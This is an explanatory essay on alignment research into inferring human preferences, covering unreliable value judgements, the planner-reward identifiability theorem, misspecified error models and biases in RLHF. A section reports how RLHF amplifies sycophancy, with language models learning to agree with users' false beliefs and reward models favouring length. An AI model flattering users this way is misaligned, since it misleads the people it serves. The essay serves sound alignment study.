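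Participants thought it bad to create an unhappy person, but they also judged that adding suffering people to an already miserable world would improve it if this raised average happiness. An agent that learned only from the second judgment might create misery on purpose. Participants gave more weight to total happiness when the researchers prompted them to reflect, which suggests that some of their first answers were mistakes by their own standards.

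Judgements about extinction depend on what people have in mind. In 2019, Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked American participants to compare no deaths, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Only about 23 per cent thought the step from 80 per cent to everyone was worse than the step from no deaths to 80 per cent. The share was about 77 per cent among people who first read that humanity would otherwise have a long and extremely good future. These answers may be consistent, because the second group was told to assume a new fact. But just reminding people to consider the long-term consequences also raised the share, so many had apparently not been thinking about the future until reminded.

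How people value future lives also depends on how they are asked. In American surveys from the early 1990s, people's choices between life-saving programmes implied that they valued one life now as much as 45 lives a century later. Shane Frederick later asked the question in several other ways, and some of the answers implied little or no preference for present lives. If an agent planned far enough ahead, its plans would depend almost entirely on which version of the question its designer had used.

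### Whether human values extend that far

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, has proposed a general explanation for such results. A machine-learning system often works well on cases like those in its training data and fails on unfamiliar ones. Dai argues that human values probably have the same weakness, because people acquired them in a narrow range of circumstances. Outside that range, their judgements may be close to random, and an agent that maximised them would be treating noise as a goal.

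One of his examples is a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be sentient. Is it wrong to switch the game off? Does it help to save the creatures first, if nobody intends to restart them? What if an identical copy is running elsewhere? People's intuitions about humans and animals give little guidance here. Leaving the game running isn't a safe default either, since it might use up resources that could do more good.

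An agent that tries to help could make the problem worse. If it searches millions of possible futures for the one that people rate highest, it may find one they rate highly because of a flaw in their judgement, just as researchers can find images that fool a classifier. For the same reason, Dai worries about moral arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

Critics of the analogy reply that people, unlike image classifiers, can notice that a case is strange and stop to reason about it. People have reasoned successfully about many things our ancestors never encountered. Dai grants that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but says that they sometimes err in the same direction, and that people can be confident enough in one to override the other. His argument is still an analogy, and nobody has measured where human values become unreliable. The results of the population experiments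 are roughly what one would expect if he is right, but hasty answers could also explain them.

*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses a challenge that also applies to familiar values. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. An evolutionary debunking argument applies the same reasoning to values. If natural selection shaped people's values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, and had no tendency to track what is truly good, then those values are unjustified.

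Some versions of the argument target every moral value, while others target only a few, such as the desire for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals. The narrow versions are more plausible, and they apply directly to new kinds of minds. Dale and Saad imagine that people are biased against digital minds only because of the kinds of cooperation that were open to our ancestors. That bias would be a poor reason to ignore digital minds' preferences, however many people shared it.

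For choices like hotels, it makes no difference to Rob where Alice's values came from, because he is trying to serve her values, not to discover moral truths. But Alice may want to give up values that have a disreputable origin, and then an agent that serves her has to consider where they came from. Dale and Saad stress that debunking arguments are extremely controversial, and they would rather have an AI system revise its values too little in response to such arguments than too much. A system that wrongly kept a value could be corrected later, but one that wrongly stopped treating killing as bad might kill everyone who could correct it.

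### Preferences that experience reveals

The economist Charles Plott was much more hopeful. In 1996 he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which is that people already have consistent preferences but need practice to find out what they are. Their first choices in an unfamiliar task are impulsive and full of errors. With repetition, feedback and real incentives, their choices become stable and reveal those preferences.

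Some evidence supports him. John List gave people at a sports-card show one of two collectibles at random and offered to swap it for the other. Ordinary visitors mostly kept whichever they had received, but experienced dealers swapped almost half the time, about as often as we would expect if the gift made no difference. The fact that preference reversals disappeared with practice may also support him, unless people had only learned to be consistent.

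Even if Plott's hypothesis is true, it is little reassurance about the orange sky. Dealers learn from hundreds of trades, and a bad one does them little harm, but humanity would get only one try. The remaining option is deliberation, which can expose a contradiction, as it seems to have done for some of Caviola's participants, but cannot supply the missing experience.

### Three diagnoses and what they mean for asking

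People's answers about a strange future may be unreliable because the right answer exists but is hard to reach. Alice would either come to hate the orange light or not, and her present guess can be wrong. In this case, people's answers have an error rate, which Rob can compare with the limits for deferring. He should look for people with similar experiences, try small and reversible versions of the plan, and give people time. If there is a right answer to reach, people with different first impressions should move towards it as they learn more.

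Several answers may instead be equally admissible. Pettigrew thinks people must give some weight to most of their other selves, but may choose how much within broad limits. Two well-informed people could therefore choose different weights without either being mistaken. Asking more questions would then help Rob find the limits, but not a single correct answer within them. He should check whether every admissible weight leads to the same decision, as every weight above 7 per cent did for the two parents. If so, he can act without resolving the disagreement. Otherwise, people have to choose, and a majority for one side isn't evidence that the other side is wrong.

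The remaining possibility is that the person has no answer yet. Pettigrew gives the example of pension contributions. Many people have never considered how much their retired selves should count, so there is no weight for an adviser to discover. He says that whether anyone may steer them in the meantime depends on one's view of paternalism, and some paternalists accept steering people only towards ends they already have. One sign that a person has no answer yet is that the view she settles on depends on which question she was asked first.

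Rob cannot then estimate how often Alice is wrong, because she does not yet have a preference that her answer could misreport. The off-switch game's proof that he gains by deferring does not apply either, since it assumes that U has a value before she replies. Asking her may still be right, but it invites her to form a preference, and Rob should tell her so. He should not treat her reply as evidence of what she wanted before, or use it to predict what she would say about other strange futures. Where he can, he should keep the options open until she has had a chance to think.

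All three diagnoses probably apply to the orange sky. How people would feel after forty years under it is a hard question, but it has an answer. There may be several admissible answers to how much their feelings should count against those of people alive now. Most people have never considered whether the colour of the sky matters apart from anyone's feelings about it, so they may have no view on that for Rob to find.

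## Why answers alone cannot separate what people want from how they err

When Alice says no to the orange-sky plan, she may be reporting her values faithfully, in which case the plan would be bad for her, or she may be turning it down because she turns down anything she cannot picture, in which case it might still be good for her. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that Rob cannot find out which explanation is right by asking more questions, no matter how many she answers.

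### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which takes any reward function and returns what someone with those wants would do in every situation. The planner therefore contains all her skills, biases and oversights. A pair fits her if applying the planner to the reward function gives exactly her behaviour, which includes her answers, the reasons she gives and the second thoughts she expresses.

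Suppose Rob already knows what Alice would do in every possible situation, so that nothing she did could surprise him. Call this behaviour π. Then

for every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π

Let p be the planner that returns her policy π whatever reward function it receives. Every reward function, paired with p, produces her behaviour, so her behaviour rules out none of them.

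Rob has no safe option either. Suppose carrying out the plan is worth 1 to Alice and dropping it is worth -1, or the other way round, and both possibilities fit everything she has said. If Rob chooses wrongly, she ends up 2 worse off than she could have been. If he tosses a coin, she ends up 1 worse off on average whichever possibility is true, and no other policy guarantees her anything better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite the general result that, whatever the agent does, there is a reward function that fits under which the person loses at least half of the most she could have lost.

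### Three readings of one answer

Armstrong and Mindermann single out three extreme pairs that fit any behaviour. Each has a more believable version that Rob might seriously consider when Alice says no.

| Extreme pair | Believable relative | What Rob should do |
|---|---|---|
| She plans perfectly, and what she wants is to do exactly what she does | She has weighed up the plan and would rather keep a blue sky | Drop the plan |
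| She always does the opposite of what she wants | She would be glad of the plan, but turns down anything she cannot picture | Carry it out, or help her to picture it |
| She wants nothing, and acts as she does regardless | She has no view, and says no to whatever sounds drastic | Decide on other grounds |

Rob could ask whether she would miss the blue sky. If she says she would miss it terribly, her answer also fits all three readings. Someone who cannot picture a change may overestimate how much it would hurt, and someone with no view may say whatever is consistent with her first answer.

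He can learn something from her answer if he already has beliefs about her planner. Suppose he thinks the plan is equally likely to be good or bad for her. He gives probability q to her always answering correctly, and 1 - q to her always answering the opposite. After she says no, the probability that the plan is bad for her is q. He should drop the plan if q is 90 per cent, but go ahead if q is 10 per cent, because the plan is then probably good for her.

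Asking more questions will not correct q if Rob is just as ignorant of the right answers to them, because both kinds of person would give the same mixture of answers. Repeating the same question has the same limitation.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the sensible pair

Hardly anyone would believe that Alice always does the opposite of what she wants. When several theories fit the same data, scientists tend to prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. It seems natural to choose planners and reward functions the same way.

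Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. Given any pair that fits, a very short program can recover Alice's behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines then turn that behaviour into any of the extreme pairs. For the person who wants nothing, the program needs a planner that ignores its input and a reward of zero. For the perfect planner, it needs a short loop that finds the best immediate action, and a reward function that pays 1 for whatever Alice would do and 0 for anything else. For the person who does the opposite, it puts a minus sign in front of both. So

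K(extreme pair) ≤ K(any pair that fits) + c

where K is the length of the shortest program and c is the length of those few extra lines. The extreme pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit. Minus signs can do the same to the sensible pair. They produce someone who wants the exact opposite of what Alice wants and pursues it backwards, and this pair is about as simple as the sensible one.

The result depends on the programming language. The lengths of the shortest programs for the same task in two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the languages, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols, and the result would then be false. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if the steps above are short in it, as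 they are in ordinary programming languages. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but this seems a small gap in the argument, because a designer who built a language to favour the sensible pair would already need to know which pair that was.

They also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the extreme ones, mainly because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would have to include such facts, whereas the extreme pairs contain no interesting information about bias.

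The conjecture may be wrong. If people's brains really work by holding desires and planning how to satisfy them, the shortest program for their behaviour might use the sensible pair, which would then be as simple as any other. Under the usual way of turning program length into probability, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so a sensible pair ten bits shorter than a rival would be about 1,000 times as probable. But changing the programming language can easily shift program lengths by more than ten bits, so such a difference might reflect the choice of language rather than anything about people.

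Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time does not solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three extreme pairs, but not mixtures that use one pair in half of all situations and another pair in the rest.

### Assuming that people are reliable somewhere

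Rob might start with questions whose answers he already knows. If he asks Alice whether she would prefer a cup of tea or a broken leg, and she gives sensible answers to twenty questions like this, he can rule out the idea that she always says the opposite of what she wants. He can do this because he assumes that people prefer tea to broken legs, an assumption he did not get from her answers.

He needs a further assumption to reason from tea to skies, because a planner could be right about tea and wrong about skies. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assume that a person plans the same way in sufficiently similar situations. They call this a strong assumption, since people may have different biases for different tasks. The assumption looks especially doubtful for hard value questions, because people in the kidney study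 were much less consistent on hard questions than on easy ones.

### Learning biases from tasks with a known goal

Shah and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn a person's biases instead of having its designers specify them. They simulated twelve kinds of people moving around small mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, misjudged risks or gave in to nearby temptations, and each kind came with and without random errors. The agent watched how they moved and inferred where the rewards were. Its score was the share of the available reward it could have collected by planning with what it inferred.

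| What the agent assumed or learned | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed that the person plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assumed that the person is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from 7,000 mazes with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The agent in the last row learned almost nothing about what people wanted, but it predicted their actions best. In new mazes, it predicted 72.4 per cent of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 63.6 per cent for the agent that had started from a perfect planner. This result is expected from the theorem. Good prediction does not show that an agent has found the right rewards, so a designer cannot use predictive accuracy to check them.

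Both successful methods relied on something that the agent could not have learned by watching, either the rewards in some mazes or the assumption that people are close to rational. To learn a planner, the agent also had to represent it with a neural network, which plans only approximately. When the person planned perfectly, an exact planner scored 98.1 per cent and the learned ones about 87. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their figures support learning more than this conclusion suggests, because the exact planner failed badly with several of the people who made random errors and averaged only 71.9 per cent over all twelve.

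Economists also study behaviour where the goal is known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods for inferring preferences from behaviour, describes a study of professional tennis players. The researchers could reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game, so they could infer what players believed about their chances from the direction of their serves. Similarly, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) recovers the biases of simulated agents whose rewards are assumed known, and leaves inferring rewards and biases together to future work.

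In the orange sky case, Rob would need a task where people judge an unprecedented, permanent change and he already knows what is best for them, but if he had such a task, he would have little need to ask them.

### Looking inside the person

Two people can behave identically for opposite reasons, and the difference may show up in how they reach their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Her opponent has been betting confidently, but she stays in the game. Her choice is consistent with two exactly opposite reward functions. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the winning pair.

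If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether the program estimated its chances from the cards or from the opponent's manner, and whether it stayed in when those chances were good or when they were bad. But this works only if a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability. The brain has no labels, so even with a complete map of Alice's brain, a neuroscientist would have to decide which activity counts as wanting, believing or making a mistake.

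### Using what people call a mistake

People constantly judge what others want and where they went wrong, and their judgments often agree. A designer could give an agent some labelled examples of biases and preferences and let it generalise. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes two possible outcomes. A few examples may be enough for the agent to grasp what a preference is and then learn the rest from psychology papers, novels and encyclopedias, or biases and preferences may be too entangled for a few examples to separate. For example, paying more for a bottle of wine because one has just seen a high number is a bias, and paying more because one likes the label may be a taste, but the two can look very similar from outside. An agent that had not grasped the distinction would treat a psychology paper only as evidence that people write such papers.

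Language models can usually distinguish a slip of the tongue from a sincere wish, which seems to support the hopeful version in everyday cases. But an agent that learns people's judgements also learns their disagreements. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of questions can also affect how people assess their own values. If Rob asked a hundred people whether Alice's refusal of the orange sky was a mistake, many would presumably just tell him whether they liked the plan.

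A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested looking for biases by comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people are more impatient in their actions than in their considered opinions. That gap may well reveal a bias, but someone still has to decide whether the actions or the opinions are mistaken. The two ways of asking in the road safety study produced a similar gap, and nothing in the answers showed which was accurate.

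### Stating the assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent needs normative assumptions to infer what people want. They do not conclude that such inference is impossible. Normative assumptions concern which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and observing behaviour cannot establish them. Examples are that people are usually close to rational and that being swayed by an irrelevant number is an error. People must already share many of these assumptions, or they could not agree about each other as often as they do.

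This seems the best of the replies, partly because the others depend on it. Known answers, known goals, brain scans and labelled mistakes all work once somebody has decided how to interpret them. A designer can write down these decisions, replace each with a rival that fits the same answers, and see whether the agent would act differently. When Alice turns down a hotel room, almost any sensible assumption leads to the same action, but when she turns down the orange sky, the three readings lead to different actions, so what the agent does depends heavily on which reading the designer assumes.

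### How far the problem reaches in practice

An agent that only has to imitate people doesn't have to separate their wants from their errors, because it needs only to predict their behaviour. The separation matters when the agent should do better than the people it learns from. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this point in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). In his "easy" problem, the agent has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it has to find only a reasonable approximation of what she wants. He considered even this problem wide open. A perfectly accurate model of the person would only reproduce her behaviour, including her mistakes. Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" because the agent needs it to work out which parts of her behaviour to discard.

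Christiano concedes that the problem is manageable in narrow domains, where people act roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. He thinks this can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or setting good policies. Rawat and Rust describe a case that supports his driving example, in which Google Maps inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

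Even there, the right planner does not guarantee the right rewards. Rawat and Rust point out that an analyst can always set the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This reproduces her behaviour perfectly, but it attributes to the action itself the value of wherever it leads. If Alice usually takes a slip road because it leads home, the agent would infer that she likes the slip road, and might keep recommending it after the motorway beyond had closed. Watching her in two sufficiently different environments can remove this ambiguity, provided the agent is right about how she plans. Otherwise, economists add assumptions, such as that people's beliefs about consequences are accurate, or that one option in every situation has a known reward. Rawat and Rust warn that the last assumption is not harmless, because if the assumed reward is wrong, the model still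 fits the behaviour perfectly but the inferred rewards are false.

How much an agent can learn about people's preferences also depends on how it assumes people learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. If the agent assumes only that her choices become nearly as good, on average, as always picking her favourite, it can learn which kind is her favourite but not whether comedies come a close second or she hates them. If it can assume that she settles into being noisily rational, with a known beta, it can work out how much she likes each kind from how often she picks it.

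If Rob doesn't know beta, he doesn't know the size of Alice's preferences either. A noisily rational Alice approves a room about 88 per cent of the time whether it is worth 20 to her and beta is 10, or it is worth 40 and beta is 20. Rob cannot tell from her answers whether she cares a lot and errs easily or cares less and errs less. The difference matters if he has to weigh her interests against someone else's.

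In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) avoid this by fixing the scale in advance. They infer values and errors together, though for language models instead of people. Three models played games in which they could keep money, share it or protect an environment. An ungenerous move might show indifference to the other player, short-sighted planning or a low weight on later rounds. The method allows for all of these, as well as random lapses and a habit of repeating the last move. It starts by assuming that the player is close to rational.

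The researchers could check the inferred values because they had told the models what to value. Across the three games, the inferred values correlated strongly with the instructions (0.87 to 0.92). But when the models were told to care only about the environment, which should have given it a weight of 1, the average estimated weight was 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another. The models may not have followed their instructions in the second game, or the method may have accounted for their errors incorrectly. When the models had no instructions, their answers to standard questions about sharing implied that they valued the other player's money about as much as their own, but their moves in the games implied that they hardly valued it.

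## Choosing a model of human error, and what a wrong one does

A designer cannot learn how people err from their answers alone, so they have to choose an error model, and a poor choice can do more damage than the errors themselves. Suppose Alice rejects unfamiliar plans 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they would be good for her. Rob, unaware of this, assumes that she answers correctly 90 per cent of the time and makes random mistakes otherwise.

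Rob proposes an unfamiliar plan to Alice that he thinks is equally likely to be good or bad for her, and she says no. On his model, she is nine times as likely to say no if the plan is bad, so he lowers the probability that it is good from 50 to 10 per cent. He asks again on two other days and gets the same answer. If he treats the three answers as independent, he lowers the probability to about 0.14 per cent. The right figure is still 50 per cent, because Alice was just as likely to reject a good plan three times as a bad one.

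Rob's model is misspecified, meaning that the truth is not among the possibilities it allows. It allows for unlucky mistakes but not for a habit, so each further rejection makes him more certain of something that her answers do not support. A designer who tested the model only on bad plans would not discover the problem, because Rob's model and the true one both predict that she rejects bad plans 90 per cent of the time.

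Raters seem to have a milder form of this habit. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes research that partly attributes the sameness of chatbots' writing to people's preference for familiar text. The paper also notes that improbable text is often defective, so disliking the unfamiliar is sometimes good judgement. If Rob dismissed every rejection of a new plan as habit, he would make the opposite mistake.

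### Whether a nearly correct model is good enough

Rob's mistake was large, since he expected Alice to reject 10 per cent of good plans and she rejected 90 per cent. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that the harm is not guaranteed to be small even when the model is nearly correct.

In their example, a person sets a dial between 0 and 1, and the agent infers whether she prefers low or high settings. The agent's model of her is right except that, if she has an extreme preference for low settings, she is vastly more likely than the model predicts to pick from one tiny interval. The interval can be so narrow that she still almost never picks from it, so the model predicts her choices almost perfectly. But if she does pick from it, the agent misses strong evidence of her extreme preference. However close the model is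 to the truth, a mismatch of this kind can push the squared error in the inferred reward above half its largest possible value.

This only happens if the quirk falls exactly where the agent happens to look, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. They also prove a more hopeful result. Under certain conditions,

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's real behaviour, and c measures how sharply her actions distinguish one possible reward from another. If the designer halves D, the bound on the squared error halves too.

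The main condition is roughly that, as a person comes to like something more, an action that has become less likely does not become more likely again. If Alice already prefers chocolate to vanilla, liking chocolate even more will not make her choose vanilla. But the condition can fail in ordinary life. She might turn down a modest hotel if she doesn't care for travel, book it if she likes travel somewhat, and turn it down again if she loves travel and is saving for a grander trip.

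Hong and colleagues tested this in small mazes and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. In the game, the agent had to use how ten people flew to infer where the landing pad was. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers gradually replaced the agent's model of a skilled pilot with a model of how these people really flew, its error in locating the pad fell steadily. The simulated biases gave similar results, with no sign that a slightly wrong model led to a terrible inference.

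### When a known bias helps

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared the harm done by a bias with the harm done by misunderstanding it. They simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, because the true rewards of real people would have been unknown. An agent observed each simulated person and calculated the probability of each possible reward function.

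When the agent knew a person's bias exactly, it often learned more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. In small random decision problems, every kind of bias except one had this effect at some strength, given enough data. A driving simulation shows why. The driver had one of four possible sets of preferences, which differed in how much speed mattered. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the preferences were, so the agent learned almost nothing from watching. It typically gave the true set a probability of about 25 per cent, no better than guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough. After watching this driver, the agent typically gave the true set a probability of about 50 per cent.

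Alice's answers could be informative in the same way. Suppose she approves 20 per cent of the unfamiliar plans that are good for her and 10 per cent of the bad ones. If Rob knows this, a no lowers his confidence that a plan is good only slightly, from 50 to 47 per cent, but a yes raises it to 67 per cent.

The benefit disappears if the agent assumes the wrong bias. When Chan and colleagues' agent treated systematically biased people as noisily rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In one maze, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because she could not see a larger one further away. The agent concluded that the nearby reward was worth nearly as much as the larger one. Assuming the wrong model did far more damage than any differences between the biases.

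An agent that knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Even modeling the wrong form of short-sightedness was an improvement. But in these simulations, the agent had a short list of possible biases that included something close to the truth, and such a list is much harder to make for real people.

### Mistakes about what the person could have chosen

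An agent can also be wrong about the options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never notices the cheaper, larger bag beside them. A robot that assumes she saw both bags will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

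Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing routes through four grids with patches of lava. Each person picked the best route available to her, but the robot assumed she was choosing from a different set of routes. The researchers measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew her real options. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 2.

In most trials, the robot lost nothing. When its set of routes included the best one but the human's did not, it lost 0.23 on average if its set contained all of her routes, and 2.06 if some were missing. The largest loss in the second case was almost 25. In the worst trials, the human had only bad routes and chose the least bad. The robot knew of shorter routes with less lava but not of the even worse route she had avoided. Her choice looked like the worst available, so the robot concluded that she preferred long routes through lava.

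Mistakes about the person's options cause zero loss on average if the person would choose the same route from either set and the robot is as likely to assume too many options as too few. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot assume too many options when in doubt, because this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely.

The same problem could arise with the orange sky. People may reject the plan because they think scientists could find a gentler one. If Rob knows that the only alternative is unchecked warming, and assumes that they know it too, he will conclude that they prefer the warming. He should ask what they think would happen if they said no.

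### The exact conditions for safety

Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly which errors a model can tolerate in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Let f be the assumed link between what people want and what they do, and let g be the real one. For models such as noisy rationality, the agent is sure to infer a reward function within a distance ε of the true one only if

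g(R) = f(t(R)), where t(R) is within ε of R for every reward function R

This means people must behave exactly as the model predicts for someone with slightly different values. The distance between two reward functions depends on how differently they rank possible ways of behaving. It is 0 if they agree completely and at most 1.

Alice's habit fails this test badly. A noisily rational person with a beta of 10 would reject a plan 90 per cent of the time if it were worth about -22 to her. If Rob assumes this model and sees enough of Alice's rejections, he will conclude that every unfamiliar plan is worth about -22 to her, including one that is worth 60.

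Much smaller errors can also be serious. Skalse and Abate prove that, if behaviour changes smoothly with a person's values, no model of that behaviour is safe against every small error in its predictions. Someone who barely cares in one direction acts almost the same as someone who barely cares in the other, so a tiny error can reverse the inferred ranking. A person who barely cares loses little from this reversal, but the measure misses that because it compares rankings and ignores how strongly people feel.

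More worryingly, Skalse and Abate prove that if an agent is even slightly wrong about how much people discount the future, the reward function it infers can be very wrong. Suppose an agent believes that $1,000 next year is worth $910 to Alice today. It could infer that she gets a bonus of 910 for entering some situation and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it a year later, because on its assumptions the two cancel out and would not affect what she does. If $1,000 next year is really worth $900 to her, the penalty offsets only 900 of the bonus, and the inferred rewards contain a false liking for that situation worth 10. If the bonus and penalty were a thousand times larger, the false liking could outweigh everything she cares about. Any error about what people's actions lead to can also cause a large error in the inferred reward function.

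### Why the results seem to disagree

Skalse and Abate ask whether any reward function could lead the agent badly astray, while Hong and colleagues' hopeful results are about average errors under favourable conditions. The agent also had less to learn in the mazes and Lunar Lander, where it inferred a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function, which leaves far more wrong answers that fit. They suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true one is not ruled out.

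They also criticise the earlier work by Hong and colleagues for assuming that one reward function fits the data best, when in most real cases many fit equally well. They add that its measure of error can be small even when two reward functions rank every option in opposite orders.

The hopeful picture seems about right for hotels, where a few numbers describe most of Alice's tastes. Value questions about unprecedented plans are closer to the worst case, because a designer can rule out very little in advance. Searching through many plans also makes bad cases more likely, for the reason Dai gives. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments amplify small errors in the reward, and they offer no guarantee about how well an agent will perform in a new environment.

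### Shared biases in language-model training

RLHF usually assumes that raters make random mistakes. Neural networks can tolerate many of these, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that they learn systematic ones. Suppose a rater's state of mind raises the chance of choosing one of two replies from 50 to 53 per cent. If similar shifts recur across many prompts, the reward model can learn to favour that type of reply, and more data does not reliably prevent this.

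Training can then amplify the bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show how in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, which studies models that agree with users' false beliefs. In the simplest case, where all agreeing replies earn one reward and all correcting replies earn another,

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(k × gap)

where the gap is the extra reward for agreeing and k is how hard training pushes the model towards high reward. If raters choose the agreeing reply 53 per cent of the time, the gap is about 0.12. A model that agreed half the time before training would then agree 77 per cent of the time with k at 10, and 92 per cent with k at 20. A model that never agreed with the false belief before training would still never do so.

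Shapira and colleagues checked how often reward models favour agreement. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, then scored the replies with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then generated several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies increased agreement on the questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the rest. The same training pressure can therefore make a model more truthful or less, depending on what the raters rewarded.

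One proposal is to subtract a penalty from the reward for agreeing replies, just large enough to stop agreement from rising during training. This requires developers to detect agreement reliably and know which beliefs are false. Experts can often identify false beliefs on factual questions, but not on value questions.

Reward models can also exaggerate biases that raters hardly have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested features such as length, structure and jargon, and found that reward models scored the reply most people preferred below the alternative in about 40 per cent of comparisons. In the training data, longer replies may often be better for other reasons, so a reward model can learn to reward length itself.

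Training can reverse people's preferences even with unlimited answers from people who fit the assumed error model exactly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on people's comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) describe a model that can make its second-best reply more likely only by making its best reply less likely. If most of the comparisons are between the second-best reply and the worst, training favours the second-best reply over the best, and average quality falls. A developer who saw this result might wrongly blame the raters.

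### Why more people do not correct a shared bias

A majority vote magnifies a small tendency to be wrong as much as a small tendency to be right, so asking more people helps only if they tend to be right. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently. If each is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. If each is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 16 per cent of the time. With 1,001 people, the figures are more than 99.9 per cent and less than 0.1 per cent.

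If all 101 people shared Alice's habit, about 91 of them would reject an unfamiliar plan. On Rob's model, the odds against the plan would be more than 10⁷⁷ to 1, even though the answers contain no information about whether the plan is good.

People's errors are also rarely independent. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a misleading picture of the orange sky has led most people to the wrong answer. Then the majority of even a million answers would be right at most 70 per cent of the time. Rob would learn more from a few people who formed their views without seeing the picture.

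Statistical methods that estimate each rater's reliability have a similar weakness. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses conflicting answers to infer both the true preferences and each rater's pattern of errors. This can identify someone who is careless or has an unusual bias. But if nine raters in ten share a bias, the method will probably treat their view as the truth and mark the tenth as unreliable.

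Pooled answers can mislead even when nobody is mistaken. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that enough noisily rational comparisons recover what people value if everyone shares the same values. The comparisons may not recover this when people's values differ and each person gives only one or two answers.

### What a designer can do about it

A designer can start by letting the assumed reliability of people's answers vary with the question. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, gave people goals to pursue and estimated beta from how often they erred. In a study with seven people, participants had difficulty steering a figure over a slippery grid but compared two routes easily. An agent that estimated beta separately for each task learned more from the steering, and no less from the comparisons, than one that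 used a default value.

Assuming too few mistakes did more harm than assuming too many. Suppose Alice mistakenly turns down a room worth 40 to her. If Rob sets beta at 20, he expects such a mistake about 12 per cent of the time, so he can still believe that she would have liked the room. If he sets it at 5, he expects one about once in 3,000 times and practically rules out that she would have liked it. Skalse and Abate find that a wrong beta does no harm if the agent already knows exactly how the person behaves, because it then changes only how strong the person's preferences seem, not their order. But when the agent has only a few answers, a wrong beta can make it far too confident.

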